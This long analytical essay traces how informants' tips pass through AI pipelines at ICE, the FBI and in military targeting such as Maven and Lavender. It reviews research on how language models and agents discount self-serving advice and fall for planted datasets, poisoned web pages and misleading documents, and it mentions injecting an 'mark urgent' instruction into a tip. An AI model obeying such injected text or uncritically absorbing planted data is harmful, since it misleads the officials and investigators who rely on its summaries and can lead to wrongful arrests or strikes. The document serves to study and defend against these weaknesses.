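Tracing sources by hand is slow, but software can automate part of the work. In *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), the computer scientists Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava studied websites that copy facts from one another. Their method treats a shared false answer as much stronger evidence of copying than a shared true one. Two independent sources will often agree on the one right answer, but they will seldom make the same mistake because there are many possible wrong answers.

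Suppose that two sources each get 20% of their facts wrong, and that every question has ten possible wrong answers, all equally likely. If one source copies, assume it copies 80% of its answers from the other. The model then gives these probabilities for a single question:

| The two answers are | If the sources are independent | If one copies the other | Likelihood ratio for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
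| The same and true | 64% | 77% | 1.2 |
| The same and false | 0.4% | 16% | 40 |
| Different | 36% | 7% | 0.2 |

Ten shared true answers raise the odds of copying about sixfold. Two shared false answers raise them about 1,600-fold.

The program isn't told which answers are false, so it starts by treating the most common answer to each question as true and uses this to estimate which sources copy. It then counts the votes again, giving copied answers less weight, and estimates each source's accuracy. The new answers change the estimates of copying, so it repeats the process until the results stop changing. In the paper's opening example, five sources list where five researchers work. Copying has spread one source's mistakes to two others, and a simple majority vote gives the wrong workplace for three of the five researchers.

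For informants, the method has two serious limits. It needs many answers from each source, and most informants report on only a few things. It also assumes that independent sources make different mistakes. Two villagers who have never met may repeat the same rumour, or accuse the same unpopular man because they know whom the army suspects. An interrogator who asks several prisoners the same leading question can get the same false answer from each. The program would detect a connection in all these cases, but an officer couldn't tell from its results whether the informants had conspired, heard the same rumour or answered a leading question.

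Looking for errors that informants share would work better in a prison than in a town. If several prisoners each said that dozens of men had been at a camp, an analyst could compare their accounts with travel records and look for matching errors in the dates. If two informants both put the same man at al-Farouq three months before he reached Afghanistan, their reports would deserve much closer scrutiny than if both had put him there at the right time.

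Language models weaken the easiest test for copying, which is to look for identical wording. The judges in Parhat's case could suspect that documents shared a source because the sentences were identical. If each department had used a model to rewrite its material, the same claim might have appeared in three different forms. A model that summarises tips can accidentally hide copying in the same way, and it can also drop a "reportedly" or the fact that an informant heard the story from his cousin. An agency can guard against this by keeping the original text with every summary and by comparing the facts asserted instead of the wording. A shared error about a street or a date often survives rewording. But if an informant who wants to pass as five witnesses asks a model for five accounts with different mistakes, neither the wording nor the errors will connect them.

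## How AI systems carry tips into arrests and air strikes

A tip usually goes through eight steps on its way to an arrest or a strike: intake, translation, summary, categorisation, linking to a person or place, ranking, human approval and action. Software can now help with most of these steps, and at each one the tip can lose information an officer would need to judge the informant.

Suppose a landlord writes anonymously to an immigration agency in Spanish. He says that a tenant sells false identity papers, that his cousin has seen them, and that the tenant owes two months' rent and won't leave. He may be right about the papers, but he also wants his flat back.

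| Step | What the next person gets | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | The landlord's words | His name, and whether he has sent other tips |
| Translation | The same story in English | Phrases such as "people say" |
| Summary | "Tenant sells false identity papers" | The cousin and the unpaid rent |
| Category | Document fraud | Any sign of a housing dispute |
| Link | The tenant's full name, address and immigration record | Which facts came from the landlord and which from a database |
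| Ranking | A place in the queue | How doubtful the claim is, as opposed to how serious |
| Human approval | An analyst's report | Whether the analyst read the original |
| Action | A name, an address and an offence | Nearly everything about the landlord |

An AI summary with no place for an informant's motives may leave them out of thousands of tips. Clerks also lost such details long before computers were used, but a clerk who notices a possible motive, such as unpaid rent, can mention it to a colleague.

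### Tips to US immigration enforcement

The best-documented case is US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which on 2 May 2025 began using a large language model to process tips from its website. ICE's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), describes the system in *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in its public inventory of AI uses. The model summarizes each tip briefly in English, whatever its original language, and recommends a case category from a fixed list. Palantir, a data analysis company, supplies the system, which runs on commercial models with no extra training on agency data.

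The published outputs include no grade of the source, no estimate of whether the tip is true, and no warning about a possible motive. Analysts may record these in their own reports, but the entry doesn't mention it.

The department's case for the system is speed. Staff used to sort tips by hand, and DHS says they can now find urgent ones sooner and get the gist of a tip before reviewing its details. The volume of tips makes this a serious argument, because a report of a child in danger shouldn't have to wait behind complaints about neighbours. In December 2025, ICE's *Supporting Statement A Suspicious/Criminal Activity Tip Reporting* put the number of tips at 515,358 a year. The agency's earlier estimate works out at about 215,000, if each tip took the ten minutes then printed on the form.

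ICE also estimates that its staff spend an average of 30 minutes on each tip, which is plenty of time to read the original and would keep about 124 people busy full time. But the agency made this estimate to calculate costs, and the statement doesn't mention the language model, which had been running for seven months.

#### What the form asks

ICE's web form accepts anonymous tips. On the form, ICE says it may pay for information it uses in criminal investigations and warns that a false statement can lead to a fine or prison. The agency would struggle to enforce that warning against someone who gave no name, though it says a tip may include the sender's internet address.

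In December 2025 ICE added 13 optional fields to its online tip form, including the subject's phone number, vehicle, criminal charges and forwarding address. None of these fields covers how the informant got the information or how he is connected to the person he is reporting. ICE's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) explains that more police and other officials were sending tips, and that the agency needed precise details from them. When people phone in a tip, an analyst interviews them without a script and can ask about both. A phone call therefore gives ICE a better chance than the web form of learning why someone is reporting.

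The informant's identity sometimes decides whether officials may use a tip at all. The Tahirih Justice Center (2022), which represents survivors of gender-based violence, pointed out to ICE that a federal law bars immigration officials from ruling against certain victims using information that comes solely from their abusers or traffickers. The bar applies even if the information is true. In instructions quoted by ILRC (2023), an immigrants' rights organisation, DHS tells staff to treat tips from such people as "inherently suspect". One example is a "landlord" who reports his tenants and may really be a trafficker. Staff can't tell whether an anonymous tip comes from such a person.

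The Tahirih Justice Center knew of a husband who had planted drugs in his wife's car and then smashed a tail light so that the police would stop her. It wanted ICE to abolish its tip form, or at least to require the informant's name and relationship to the subject. Neither organisation could say how many tips come from abusers, and requiring names would put off frightened witnesses. Asking about the relationship while allowing anonymity would deter fewer of them. Some people would lie, but analysts would have an answer to check.

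#### From Spanish to an English summary

Analysts can click a button to translate a foreign-language tip in full, but the English summary appears whether or not they do. An analyst who can't read Spanish and doesn't click has only the model's summary of a Spanish tip. This is a bigger problem with languages such as Turkish, in which a verb ending can show that the speaker heard about an event but didn't see it. English needs extra words for that, and a short summary may leave them out.

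The recommended category also affects ranking, since staff use it to pick out urgent tips. An informant can exploit this by writing "trafficking" instead of "false papers". People who denounced others in civil wars similarly chose whichever offence would get the army to act. An informant could also write an instruction in his tip telling the model to mark it urgent, a trick that researchers have tested on other systems.

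#### What a database match proves

Analysts at the tip line then search government databases, write a report and send it to the field office responsible for the area. In the landlord's case, they might confirm the tenant's name, address and nationality. These details would be correct even if the landlord had made up the claim about false papers, because he would know his tenant's name and address. But confirming them makes the report look better supported than the original accusation.

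The search may also show that the tenant has overstayed his visa. If officers arrest him for that, the false tip could count as a success, much like the one about Abdul Zahir's chemical weapons.

ICE uses another Palantir tool, ELITE, to find people. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* says that a language model extracts addresses from criminal records and that officers check the results. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) describes a broader tool. According to internal ICE material it cites, reported by the news site 404 Media, ELITE maps possible deportation targets, compiles files on them and gives each address a confidence score. Officers have also testified that they use it to find "target rich" areas.

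The address score rates only the address, so "95%" beside a tenant's name should mean that the tenant probably lives there, not that the accusation is true. No public document shows ICE passing tips from the tip line to ELITE, though both help produce leads for officers. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that the government never published a legally required privacy assessment of ELITE. ICE also pays private contractors to locate people, which gives the contractors their own reasons to report an address.

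### What "not high-impact" means

Since April 2025, US agencies have followed the Executive Office of the President's memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Under it, an AI system is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, have someone uninvolved in its development review that assessment, and monitor the system once it is in use. They must also train the staff who use it, provide human oversight and, where appropriate, let affected people appeal. If they can't meet these requirements, they must stop using the system or obtain a waiver.

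DHS classes the tip system as "not high-impact", so none of these requirements applies. In January, the department had 108 active systems in that class and 51 in the high-impact class, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Another 46, including ELITE, were of types that the memo presumes to be high-impact, but officials decided that they weren't. Officials must explain such decisions in writing, and the ELITE entry includes an explanation. The tip entry has none because DHS never presumed that system to be high-impact. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department moved only one system, an airport security tool, up to high-impact when it revised its inventory in July.

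The classification is defensible if analysts work as DHS says they do. The model doesn't order arrests, and an analyst searches the databases before any field office hears about the tip. But the Executive Office of the President says a system can be high-impact with or without human review, so whether the classification is right depends on how much the analyst relies on the summary and the category. An analyst with a long queue could rely on them far more than one with half an hour to spend on the tip.

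With little work, DHS could check how often the language model's summaries leave out a motive, a second-hand source or an expression of doubt. Staff could compare 500 tips with their summaries and count the omissions. The department may have run a test like this, but its inventory entry doesn't list one. The privacy assessments that ICE cites for the tip line date from 2012 and 2020, years before the model was introduced.

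### The FBI's scores for public tips

The FBI gives tips a numerical score. Its National Threat Operations Center in West Virginia received an average of 4,300 calls and electronic tips a day in 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024). The Department of Justice's 2023 AI inventory describes a system called "Complaint lead value probability", which scores the text of an electronic tip or the written synopsis of a call. According to an earlier department inventory, the highest-scoring tips go to the front of the queue for human review.

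The "lead value" score estimates the chance that staff will act on a tip, for example by referring it to another agency or opening a threat record, or that the tip mentions a threat to life. It does not measure whether the tip is true. The FBI trained the system on what its reviewers had done with past complaints. If those reviewers often passed on well-written hoaxes, the system would learn to give them high scores.

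This is a sensible way to order the queue. A report of a planned school shooting needs attention within minutes even if there is only a 2% chance that it is true. The danger is that an agent may later take a high score as a sign that the informant is believable.

An FBI official quoted in FedScoop's *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips* said that a human assesses every tip. The Department of Justice describes an exception for social media posts directed to the FBI, which people review only if the posts score above a threshold. Perhaps the FBI doesn't count those posts as tips. The Washington Times reported that another official, Cynthia Kaiser, said in June 2024 that the models review tips after a person has. Used this way, software can catch a tip that a reviewer missed, and its mistakes do much less harm than if it screened tips first.

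Emails that FedScoop obtained show the FBI knew the scores would sometimes be wrong. In September 2019 an FBI technology specialist wrote about two tips that "would have been closed in the new workflow" and warned colleagues not to expect the algorithm to catch everything. The FBI blacked out how reviewers had marked the two tips. The specialist also called the sample very small, so the email doesn't provide an error rate.

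By May 2026 the FBI had given AI more of the work. The Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026) reports that Patel, the bureau's director, wrote that AI tools now transcribe calls, draft summaries and compare each call with other complaints. If the bureau still scores calls from their summaries, as it did in 2023, a detail omitted by the model that summarizes a call can't affect the score given by the next model. Comparing calls could expose a dishonest informant who makes the same accusation under several names, but it could also make an accusation look stronger because several members of one family phoned it in.

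Patel says the tools helped prevent a massacre at a school in North Carolina, but he gave no figures for false alarms or missed tips. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that in January the bureau had not completed the required safeguards for any of the nine high-impact systems it had disclosed as in use. The article doesn't say whether tip scoring is one of them.

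### Raids and strikes blamed on feuds

The White House memo doesn't cover national security systems, and the Defense Department doesn't have to publish an inventory of its AI. Outsiders learn about informants and military targeting mainly from inquiries and reporters, and the clearest cases predate the software.

On 20 December 2001, American aircraft attacked a convoy near Khost, in eastern Afghanistan, killing dozens of people. Survivors said the passengers were tribal elders on their way to Kabul for the inauguration of Hamid Karzai, the new Afghan leader. They said Pacha Khan Zadran, a local commander whom the elders had refused to support as governor, had told his American allies that the convoy was carrying al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders. Zadran denied it. American commanders insisted the convoy was a legitimate target and said people in it had fired missiles at the aircraft.

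A month later, US special forces raided two compounds in Uruzgan province, killed at least 16 people and took 27 prisoners, all of whom they soon released. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, conceded that the dead were not Taliban or al-Qaeda fighters, though he defended the soldiers because people in the compounds had shot at them. The journalist Anand Gopal, in *No Good Men Among the Living* (2014), traced the raid to accusations between local rivals. The raid is stronger evidence than the Khost case because the US admitted that it had the wrong people.

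On 22 August 2008, American and Afghan forces raided Azizabad, a village in western Afghanistan, in search of a Taliban commander and called in air support. The United Nations mission found that 90 civilians had died, 60 of them children. An American investigation counted 33 civilians and 22 insurgents among the dead, and concluded that the intelligence behind the raid was credible.

Villagers blamed Mohammad Nader, who had a feud with the family of Reza Khan, one of the dead. An Afghan court later sentenced Nader to death for giving the Americans false information. A 2010 report by the US Senate Armed Services Committee on private security companies found that the two sides had competed to supply guards to a contractor at a nearby airbase. But the committee also described the gathering at Khan's house as a Taliban meeting, and an informant's grudge against a target does not prove that his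 tip is false.

Recent cases are harder to assess. In September 2025 the US military killed Omar Abdullahi in northern Somalia and called him an arms dealer for the armed group al-Shabaab. Local elders said he was a clan elder who settled disputes. The military hasn't said publicly who identified him, so outsiders can't tell whether a feud was involved.

Officers can also connect good information to the wrong person. In *The Takhar Attack* (2011), Kate Clark investigated an air strike of September 2010. The Americans had been tracking a Taliban official, Muhammad Amin, and decided from telephone intelligence that he was using the name Zabet Amanullah. They killed a man called Zabet Amanullah, who was campaigning in an election, and nine others. The researcher Michael Semple later met Amin alive in Pakistan, but the US military maintained that it had killed the right man. Once analysts had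 merged the two identities, even reliable reports about Amin counted against Amanullah.

### Informants' reports in Maven and Lavender

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find vehicles, buildings and other objects in drone video. Palantir's Maven Smart System has since combined many kinds of military data on one screen, where officers can choose targets and assign weapons to them. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that an American army corps using the system could match the output of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of about 2,000. Some of the people no longer needed would have handled paperwork, but others might have known that an informant owed the target money.

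Public descriptions of Maven focus on images, radar and other sensors. A report from a human source could enter the system through the intelligence databases it draws on. Nobody outside the military can say how often this happens, how much weight such a report gets, or whether an officer who sees the proposed target also sees the report's grade, such as B3.

In April 2024 Yuval Abraham of the Israeli magazine +972 described Israel's Lavender system, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army had checked a few hundred by hand and found that about 90% were connected to a militant group. If that rate held for all 37,000, the system marked about 3,700 people who had no such connection.

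Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. That check would catch a phone that had passed from a fighter to his sister, but not a male shopkeeper whom the system had wrongly marked.

The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The officers mostly described signs drawn from surveillance, such as being in a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often. Israel also runs informants in Gaza, and Lavender could well contain their reports, but neither the officers nor the military said whether it does. If an informant's accusation helped raise a man's score, an officer who saw only the score couldn't question the informant's motives.

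### Old records at Minab

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, the AI system Maven helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children.

No one has blamed an informant for this strike. US officials quoted in the press pointed to outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly used Claude, a model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final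 decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

Informants' reports also go out of date. An A1 grade means that the source was reliable and the claim was confirmed when it was graded, but a targeted building may have changed hands since. The person making the final decision will notice this only if the date appears with the target and they have time to check it.

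### Whether human reviewers catch the errors

DHS, the FBI, Anthropic and the Israeli military all cite human review as a safeguard. The best measurements of how well such review works come from other fields, especially medicine.

A 2025 experiment by Joshua Biro and colleagues is the nearest equivalent to checking a tip summary. They asked 20 primary care doctors to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained planted errors. On average the doctors missed about two thirds of the errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. The doctors sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited. This was a simulation, and doctors might take more care with real patients, or less when they are busy.

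Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%. The researchers chose the wrong suggestions deliberately, so these figures don't show how often AI misleads radiologists in practice.

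Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a more military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asking 9,000 people in nine countries to identify aircraft with or without advice from an AI system or a human. Over-reliance on AI was most common among people who knew a little about it and less common among those who knew more. The participants were members of the public, so the result applies only loosely to trained officers. Still, it suggests that a short introductory course could make reviewers trust the software more without making them better at checking it.

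The most encouraging evidence comes from a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. Their informants include estranged parents and angry neighbours. For a time, a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the staff's decisions with the scores the software should have shown. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault.

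Besides the score, these workers knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found a related pattern in 2024 when they combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both only when the people were better at the task than the AI.

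An analyst can be better than the model at judging a motive, but only if he can see the evidence. None of these experiments measured how often analysts notice that a summary has left out an informant's interest in the result. The analyst handling the landlord's tip could spot the unpaid rent in seconds if he had the original beside the summary, but with only the summary and the databases, he could check for the full half hour and find nothing wrong.

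## How often AI models notice a planted or self-serving report

An analyst may see only a summary of the landlord's tip, written by a model that read the whole original. To protect the analyst from a self-interested informant, the model needs two skills. It has to give the landlord's accusation less weight if he mentions the unpaid rent, and notice a problem without knowing his motive if he doesn't. Researchers have tested both skills, mostly with adverts, web pages and datasets. Models are fairly good at discounting a stated motive in simple cases, but poor at noticing a problem when the motive is hidden.

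### Discounting a motive the model can see

In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first tested models with a guessing game. A model estimated how many more blue dots than yellow ones a blurred picture contained, then saw a number from another player, who had an easier picture with the same answer. Sometimes the number was the other player's advice, and sometimes it was that player's real answer, which the model had "spied". GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved further towards spied answers than towards advice, as people do. Both models also relied less on the other player when they were competing against that player.

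The second experiment came closer to a paid informant. Someone recommended an option in finance, property or medicine, and the researchers varied how close he was to the listener and how much he would earn. They compared the models' reactions with a formula for rational discounting, which assumes that a speaker aims for:

**λ × the listener's gain + (1 − λ) × his own gain**

λ measures the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (pure self-interest) to 1 (pure altruism). A selfish salesman with a large commission would recommend the product whether or not it was good, so his recommendation has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A friend who earns nothing from the sale would recommend it only if he thought it was good.

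Four large models of the time matched the formula well, with correlations from 0.79 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement, and GPT-4o matched it best. Three reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, had correlations from 0.33 to 0.72. One of these, DeepSeek-R1, showed no sensible discounting when it was advising a user instead of deciding for itself.

A model could misjudge a speaker's trustworthiness and reward and still get a high score, because the researchers put the model's own ratings of both into the formula. The scores are also correlations, so they don't measure how much a model reduces its trust in biased speakers. A model that reduced its trust in every biased speaker by a tenth of the right amount could score close to 1.

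The models did much worse on real material. The researchers took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the product names, and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B about the product, the channel's trustworthiness and the value of the deal to the channel. The correlations fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Part of the drop may come from the test itself, because every speaker was paid and so motives varied less than in the invented cases. But the models also did worse on long transcripts than on short ones, which suggests that other details distracted them. Adding a sentence that told them to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations to between 0.03 and 0.31. Models may similarly overlook an informant's motive in a long report, such as when a landlord mentions the rent halfway through a complaint.

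### Newer models and an adviser with a hidden aim

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models had to find a safe download among malicious websites, choose the best of several online listings without falling for a scam, or pick the code change that fixed a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, sent them suggestions after the researchers secretly instructed it either to help or to mislead them.

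Without advice, the six models solved about 71% of the tasks on average. Honest advice raised this to 91%, and misleading advice cut it to about 31%. With only 24 tasks, the results for individual models are rough, but all six did worse when misled. Models that were better at a task on their own were not reliably better at resisting bad advice about it.

When asked, the models could often tell good advice from bad. On a scale from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), they rated the misleading suggestions −0.47 on average and the honest ones 0.54. But they mostly didn't use this ability while doing the task. Robinson and colleagues think this naive trust may come from training that rewards models for satisfying users.

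The researchers tried two defences. A warning that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18 of the 41 points lost to misleading advice. A more elaborate method, which they call a vigilance harness, recovered 36. In this method, the model answers three questions separately: what the adviser wants it to do, how good that action would be, and what it would do by itself. The model answers the last two without seeing the adviser's words, so a persuasive argument can't affect them. A formula then weighs the model's own ability against its changing trust in the adviser.

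Both defences removed most of the benefit of honest advice. That advice had added 20 points, of which the warning removed 16 and the harness 17. The formula explains why. Suppose a model can solve 70% of the tasks alone and starts out undecided about the adviser. If the adviser's first suggestion conflicts with the model's own choice, the model will follow it only if it rates the suggestion at about 0.9 or higher. The harness therefore protects the model largely by making it ignore advice. That can work for a model that is already good at the task, but an army that knows nobody in a town can't fall back on its own knowledge when it ignores its informants.

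### Planted datasets

Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested whether AI research agents would notice false data they had found themselves. These agents are models that can search, download files and run analyses without step-by-step instructions. The researchers altered real datasets on five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and wrote misleading descriptions of them. They kept the files in private repositories that looked public to the agents. Without mentioning any dataset, they asked three agents to research the topics: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (running Gemini 3.1 Pro).

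Across 450 runs, the agents downloaded the planted data 84% of the time. In half of all runs, the agent included the false findings in its results without any caveat. The agents flagged a problem in only 27 runs (6.0%). In 23 of those, they blamed a mistake in the data or methods, and in the other four they clearly suspected manipulation. Codex flagged problems most often, in 11.3% of its runs, compared with 4.7% for Claude and 2.0% for Gemini. No combination of agent and prompt exceeded 14%.

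More cautious prompts made the attack less successful without making the agents better at detecting it. The shortest prompt was a single neutral sentence, and the longest asked for a critical analysis that contrasted theories and discussed possible bias. The share of runs that ended in a false conclusion was 61% with the shortest prompt and 27% with the longest. Detection rates showed no reliable trend, at 3% for the shortest prompt, 9% for an intermediate one and 6% for the longest.

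One reason for the improvement is that longer prompts led the agents to search differently, so they downloaded the planted data less often (77% of the time instead of 91%). That explains less than half of the improvement. In other runs, the agents downloaded the data and then dropped it for ordinary reasons, such as its lack of peer review or its inability to show cause and effect. Someone who looked only at the conclusions would think the critical prompt had taught the agents to recognise false data.

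The agents sometimes made the planted data look more trustworthy than its description did. One wrote that the study was pre-registered, meaning the researchers had publicly committed to their methods in advance, although nothing in the files said so. Others doubted the genuine dataset because of criticism in the planted one. An informant could exploit the same weakness by discrediting an honest witness before the witness speaks.

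In another 450 runs, Gyevnár and colleagues compared the short prompt with two defences. In the first, they told the agent to behave like a rigorous, sceptical scientist. In the second, they also told it to audit each dataset's provenance by looking for papers that used the dataset, checking signs of its popularity, running simple statistics, comparing it with related datasets and considering whether anyone had manipulated it.

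| Instructions | Runs in which the agent flagged the data | Runs in which the attack at least partly succeeded | Cases flagged by at least one of three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 8% | 77% | 20% |
| Sceptical scientist | 31% | 55% | 72% |
| Sceptical scientist and provenance audit | 77% | 9% | 96% |

The audit works much better than a general instruction to be careful, because it gives the agent specific things to check. The comparison with related datasets was the best predictor of a high-risk rating, followed by the simple statistics. The audit also rejected genuine datasets in three cases, which the researchers count as a false positive rate of 2.0%. Using several agents catches more planted data because the agents tend to miss different cases, but it would also produce more false alarms.

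### One false claim among many pages

Planted material can be much smaller than a dataset. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, three open-source systems that search the web and write reports with citations. All three ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model. The researchers asked 176 questions on subjects such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling subscriptions. They intercepted the search results and added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business to one page the system often retrieved, such as a Reddit thread.

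The researchers counted how often a report cited the altered page and how often it named the invented product or business, which was their main measure of success. Depending on the system, 22% to 37% of all reports named it. When the system had retrieved the altered text, the range was 38% to 51%. In those cases, a fake roadside assistance company was named in 45% to 100% of reports, while a fake cryptocurrency was never named in more than 30%.

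User-written pages made up 12% of the citations in reports from Google's commercial research service and 0.4% in reports from OpenAI's. The researchers didn't attack either service because that would have meant posting false claims on the live web.

The planted claim is hard to catch by comparing the finished report with a clean one, because the system rewrites the claim in its own style, gives it a citation and leaves most of the report alone. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same content, altered reports scored 0.86 to 0.89 against clean reports on the same question. Pairs of clean reports on the same topic scored only 0.72 to 0.80, so an altered report doesn't stand out. These scores somewhat exaggerate how well altered reports blend in, because the clean pairs answered differently worded questions. Outside an experiment, though, the overseer wouldn't have a clean report to compare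 against.

Filters that look for strange wording also fail, because the planted text was more fluent than real people's posts. Asking a model to screen every page would increase the number of model calls by 33% to 61%, and Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how much it would catch. Blocking user-written sites in Co-STORM stopped the attack and lowered the reports' quality scores only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. But those scores may not reflect the loss of first-hand accounts, which an army would also lose if it stopped listening to civilians.

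Newer models have the same weakness. In *DRNOISE* (2026), adding one misleading document cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 82% to 16%. The model had also retrieved the truth in all 100 runs the researchers checked, but it searched less after finding the false answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best under attack, at 26%. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) found a similar collapse in accuracy in six leading models when a plausible false article came first in the search results. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), one misleading document raised the average rate of false conclusions from zero to 55%. Extra checks before and after the research lowered that rate, but not to zero.

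An informant doesn't need to write well to mislead a model. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that a plain false statement harms a model's accuracy if it is relevant to the question, and that a more persuasive style makes little difference. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models prefer sources with better reputations, but that repeating a claim can reverse this preference and instructions don't fully correct the problem. A model could therefore make the mistake Judge Garland warned about in Parhat's case, treating one claim in three documents as three claims.

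True information can mislead a model if it concerns something slightly different from what the model was asked. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, gave search agents accurate documents that answered a similar but different question, and the agents' accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average. American officers made a similar mistake when they applied information about a Taliban official to another man, Zabet Amanullah, and killed him.

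These experiments used different tasks, so comparing their results can't show whether models are improving. More capable models aren't necessarily more cautious. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 and MiMo v2.5 were equally accurate without the misleading document, but with it they switched to the false answer on 80% and 96%, respectively, of the questions they had otherwise got right. Companies have released stronger models since these tests. Those models may do better, but their higher scores on other work aren't enough to show that they will.

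### Using reliability and contradictions as a filter

Some defences use information about the sources before the model writes its answer. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) describe one for systems that answer questions from search results:

1. The model answers the question separately from each page.
2. A second, smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradictions.
3. The software finds the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two groups are the same size, it prefers the one with higher-ranked pages.
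4. The model writes its final answer from that group alone.

If eight pages agree on an answer and two false ones give another, the software keeps the eight. The researchers prove that it keeps all the honest pages and no false ones if the honest pages all agree, fewer than half the pages are false, and the second model never misjudges a contradiction. If the second model sometimes makes mistakes, they prove that the chance of keeping a false page shrinks rapidly as the number of pages grows, as long as no more than a fifth of the pages are false and the model's error rates stay below certain limits. In simulations with ten pages, the method still worked with about three false ones.

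The table gives the share of 100 questions about current events that models answered correctly using ten pages. For the last two columns, the researchers replaced one of the ten pages with false statements.

| | No false page | False page ranked first | False page ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no filter | 77% | 45% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini, filter | 76% | 70% | 76% |
| Mistral-7B, no filter | 64% | 43% | 17% |
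| Mistral-7B, filter | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The filter reduced accuracy only slightly and added less than half a second per question with ten pages. A version for 50 pages, which samples pages according to their rank, added about a second. That version was much weaker when the false page ranked first. In one test, the false page then survived the filter for 61% of questions, compared with 1% when it ranked last.

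This matters for informants because a high grade is easier to earn than a high search ranking. Search companies have spent decades making it hard for outsiders to push a page to the top, but an informant can earn a high grade with minor tips. A filter that weights reports by grade would then make his lie more likely to be accepted.

The filter also needs honest sources who have addressed the same question. Suppose an army has ten reports from a street. In one, an informant accuses the shopkeeper of storing weapons, and the other nine don't mention him. In the experiments, the software discarded any page from which the model answered "I don't know". Here it would discard the nine reports and keep the accusation. If two of the accuser's brothers repeated his story and one honest neighbour denied it, the software would discard the neighbour's denial.

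### From web pages to tips about people

None of these experiments gave a model tips accusing private individuals. The closest evidence comes from *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), which compared motive ratings by Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models with people's ratings, using scenarios from a psychology study of whistleblowers. The models rated motives as less malicious and more virtuous than people did. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) adds that a model can reach the same moral verdict as a person while attributing different motives. People may be too cynical about whistleblowers, so their ratings can't be treated as ground truth. Still, a model that interprets motives generously is poorly suited to catching malicious reports, such as those from a neighbour with a grudge.

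The models' tendency to accept what they read probably extends to tips, but the best defences probably work less well on them. The provenance audit relied heavily on comparing a dataset with others on the same subject, and there may be no comparable data about a private person. If an accusation includes dates and places, a model can check them against travel records, as investigators did with Basardah and Smirnov, but an accusation like "He sells false papers" contains almost nothing to check.

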